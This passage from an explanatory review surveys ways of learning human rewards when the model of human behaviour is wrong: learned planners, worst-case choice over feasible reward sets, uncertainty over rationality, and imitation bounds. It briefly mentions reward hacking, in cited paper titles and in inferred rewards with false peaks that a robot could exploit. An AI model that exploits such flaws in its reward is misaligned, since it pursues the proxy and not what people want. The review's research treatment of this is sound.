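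Most of the experiments used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 labelled tasks, each with 100 recordings of behaviour and rewards for 10,000 situations. In one test, the recordings were gestures towards where an object should go, without any attempt to pick it up. A score of 1 means the robot finished exactly at the goal, and 0 means it got no closer than where it started. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, while one trained on the true rewards scored 0.90. Methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

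Systematic errors did less damage than random ones, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The network can learn to correct for a demonstrator who always reaches for a point on the opposite side of the goal, but no amount of training can recover a goal that random movements have obscured.

The amount of labelled data needed depends on the task. For reaching towards a point, 80 tasks with 1,000 labelled situations each gave a score of 0.79, compared with 0.93 for the full dataset. For picking up and placing an object, the corresponding scores were 0.27 and 0.78. When the labelled situations left gaps, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks that a robot could exploit.

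All of this behaviour came from scripts that worked the same way on labelled and new tasks. Real people are less consistent. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption and call it very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, a system calibrated on laboratory students could mistake the extra noise in online workers' choices for preferences. People also change with practice, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning a person's errors assume a fixed policy.

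The labels are another weak point. Researchers usually know the reward because they set it, for example by paying participants a fixed amount per point. If a participant then gives losses extra weight, this counts as a mistake under the label, even if losing really feels worse to her. The labels therefore rest on the researchers' assumption about what people want.

The reward used as a label can also differ from what people understood the task to be. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, asked 12 people to guide a robot arm while keeping a cup close to the table. Their formula added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually. A system trained on movements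 like these, labeled with that formula, would learn to infer a reward for abrupt movement from a gentle one.

Calibration could also cover what people believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a person rating code misses a security flaw. A learner can still infer what she values from her ratings if it correctly accounts for what she believed about the code. Developers might estimate such beliefs by planting known flaws in test tasks, but would again have to assume that people make the same mistakes elsewhere.

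### Choosing for the worst case

When several reward functions fit the evidence equally well, most methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set and choose the option x with the smallest worst-case loss:

minimise over x: max L(r, x), for r in F

F is the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the evidence, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function.

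This can change the decision. Suppose an assistant choosing for someone in the running example can also accept a smaller gamble, with an even chance of winning $46 or losing $40.

| Choice | Value if losses really hurt more | Value if only money matters | Worst loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline both | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| Accept $110/$100 gamble | −$5 | +$5 | $5 |
| Accept $46/$40 gamble | −$1 | +$3 | $2 |

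The smaller gamble isn't the best choice under either reward function, so an assistant that settled on one of them would never pick it. But it has the smallest worst-case loss, because it isn't far short of the best choice under either one.

In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person, Alice, moves along a road and passes balls, squares and triangles that she values differently. The learner had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. Six pieces of feedback left a range from −0.62 to 1.02, and the true value was 0.39. Choosing the midpoint, 0.2, minimizes the worst-case error, which is then 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward function compatible with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

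The range from −0.62 to 1.02 includes zero, so the feedback didn't even show which way Alice preferred to steer. Lazzati and Metelli gave their algorithm exact knowledge of the policies involved, so all the remaining uncertainty came from the kind of feedback. More recordings of the same behaviour would not reduce it, but a new comparison might.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the feasible set, and the human model determines what the set contains. A less strict method includes every reward function under which the person's behaviour is within some tolerance of optimal. People who accept the $110/$100 gamble 44% of the time fall about $2.20 short of the best choice on average if losses hurt more, and about $2.80 short if only money matters. A tolerance of $2.50 would therefore exclude the second explanation, and the assistant would confidently decline the gamble.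 A tolerance of $3 would keep both explanations. The assistant can't tell from the behaviour which tolerance is right.

If the set of compatible reward functions is too large, the method stops being useful. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that without a limit on the size of rewards, the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy, so this measure cannot rank them. The earlier cafe example shows how such a set can arise. The paper proposes using the average of the compatible functions instead of the worst one. An average is less cautious and depends on how much weight each function gets.

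Researchers have also applied worst-case methods to training AI systems. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all reward functions close to a learned one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the learned reward is correlated with the true one to a known degree. The paper suggests extending the method to a range of correlations, since the assumed figure could be wrong. Both methods require someone to decide how wrong the learned reward might be.

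### Lowering confidence when nothing fits

A learner can also watch for signs that none of its reward functions is right. Bayesian methods normally ask only which of the available explanations fits best, even if they all fit badly. Bobu and colleagues therefore treat the rationality parameter β as unknown and estimate it together with the reward parameters θ:

P(θ, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ, β) P(θ, β)

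If β is zero, every θ predicts the same random behaviour, and the learner keeps its earlier beliefs.

In a simplified example, a robot thinks a person is equally likely to care about a table or a laptop. She then pushes the robot's arm in a way that has a probability of 0.2% if she cares about the table and 0.03% if she cares about the laptop. With β fixed, the robot's confidence in "table" rises from 50% to 87%. If the robot also considers that the push might be unrelated to both, in which case the push has a probability of 10% whichever she cares about, its confidence rises only to 50.4%.

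The demonstrations by 12 people mostly showed the intended effect. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot's model included, the robot reached the right answer with high confidence in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the model did not include, the robot had low confidence in every explanation.

The method failed when the two concerns happened to coincide. When the starting position changed, some people's movements away from their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. More varied demonstrations helped, because some people ignored the laptop when choosing a path.

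In a study, another 12 people corrected the arm as it moved. Estimating β significantly reduced the robot's errors when the corrections concerned something outside its model, but made no significant difference when the model covered them. People also reported less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. Ignoring corrections it can't explain keeps a robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

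A newer method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), measures uncertainty by disagreement. It lowers an action's score when several networks disagree about its value or when annotators disagree about its reward, and it assumes that the measured uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. This assumption fails for biases most people share, as in the Linda problem, because the annotators, and probably the networks trained on their judgments, would mostly agree on the wrong answer.

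Confidence measures are no help with the running gamble either, because both explanations fit people's choices perfectly.

### Copying people without inferring what they want

An AI system can avoid assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour by copying the behaviour. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain why this is safer than it may sound. Suppose that the total reward for a run of behaviour always lies between 0 and 1, and that each situation includes a record of everything before it, as in writing text. Then

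max over r of [J(person; r) − J(copy; r)] = TV(person, copy)

J is the expected total reward under a reward function r, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of runs. If the distance is 0.05, the copy's expected total reward is at most 0.05 below the person's, whatever she wants.

A learner often can't copy a person exactly, as its network may be too small or it may lack information the person had. Behaviour cloning, the usual method, chooses the policy that makes the person's recorded actions most probable. Under such misspecification, it can choose a much worse copy than the best one available.

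One possible copy of the person, A, is perfect over runs of 100 steps except in one starting situation out of 1,000. In that situation the person always makes the same move, and A gives that move a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every step. A's average penalty per run is 0.001 × 100 × log(10,000), or 0.92. Another copy, B, handles that situation correctly, but everywhere else it goes left 55% of the time when the person goes left 50% of the time. B's average penalty is 0.50, so with enough data behaviour cloning selects B. But A's distance from the person is at most 0.001, while B's is about 0.38 because its small errors accumulate.

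Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the squared error of behaviour cloning can exceed that of the best available copy by a factor proportional to the number of steps. They measure error with the Hellinger distance, which is closely related to total variation. Any method that adds up separate errors for each step has the same problem in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Their proof of this second result uses cases in which the best copy is almost perfect, so it is less informative about learners with larger unavoidable errors.

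The data contain enough information to avoid the problem. A method that compares policies over whole runs can use this information, but the computation is impractical for large networks. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast algorithm can remove the growth entirely for a simple class of text models.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can practise in the environment. For example, a self-driving car that can't recognise hand gestures has to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes matter. The method repeatedly searches for a reward function that scores the person higher than the learner, and the learner practises to close the gap. This is a form of IRL, but it uses the reward functions only to test the learner, not to estimate what the person wants.

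For tasks of H steps, the learner's average shortfall is at most

Hε₁ + H²ε₂ + H√(log|R|/n)

where ε₁ measures how far the learner's limitations prevent it from improving at a typical step, ε₂ is the error from imperfect practice, |R| is the number of reward functions considered and n is the number of rounds. Practice can reduce the second and third terms but not the first. The formula is useful only if ε₁ is small. Without such a condition, the amount of practice needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

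Where the learner starts practising also matters. Starting from situations in the person's demonstrations normally saves time, but a misspecified learner may never reach them. A robot that can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball could practise dunking from near the rim when it should be learning a layup. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues found that data from less skilled policies that the learner could follow made better starting points than the expert's data. In one test, they put a barrier across the expert's path through a maze.

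An assistant that copies a person perfectly also repeats the person's mistakes. In the running gamble example, it loses $2.20 or $2.80 on average, but this is less than the worst-case loss of $5 from always accepting or always declining. Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation methods are in effect worst-case methods.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* mentions a 2007 method by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire that sometimes does better than the person it learns from. The method requires knowing which features of a situation are good, such as fewer collisions for a driver.

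A copy is also a poor guide to new environments. If a road closes, a record of the commuter's usual turns doesn't show whether she would prefer a faster detour or a quieter one. *GRAIL* (2026) uses imitation learning only to recognise which of a few known goals someone is pursuing. Its tests include simulated agents that habitually prefer one of several equally short paths. Knowing the commuter's goal would help after a road closure, but only if the system had learned to recognise it.

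### Data, assumptions and failures compared

Developers can combine these strategies. For example, they could use tasks with known rewards to estimate how much imperfect behaviour the feasible set must allow for, and a system could copy people wherever its confidence in the inferred rewards is low.

| Strategy | Data needed | Assumption kept | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner | Behaviour in thousands of similar tasks, preferably some with known rewards | People plan alike across tasks and, if no rewards are known, almost optimally | Flaws in the learned planner distort the rewards |
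| Learn rewards directly from behaviour | Many tasks with known rewards | People behave alike on labelled and new tasks, and the labels are right | Wrong rewards for unfamiliar people or situations |
| Choose for the worst case | Any feedback that rules out some reward functions | The true reward function is in the set | Useless caution if the set is too large, false security if it is too small |
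| Lower confidence when nothing fits | Varied demonstrations or corrections | A missing concern makes the behaviour hard to explain | The learner mistakes a missing concern for one it knows |
| Copy behaviour | Many full demonstrations, and often practice in the environment | The person's behaviour is good enough to copy | Small errors accumulate, and the copy repeats the person's mistakes |
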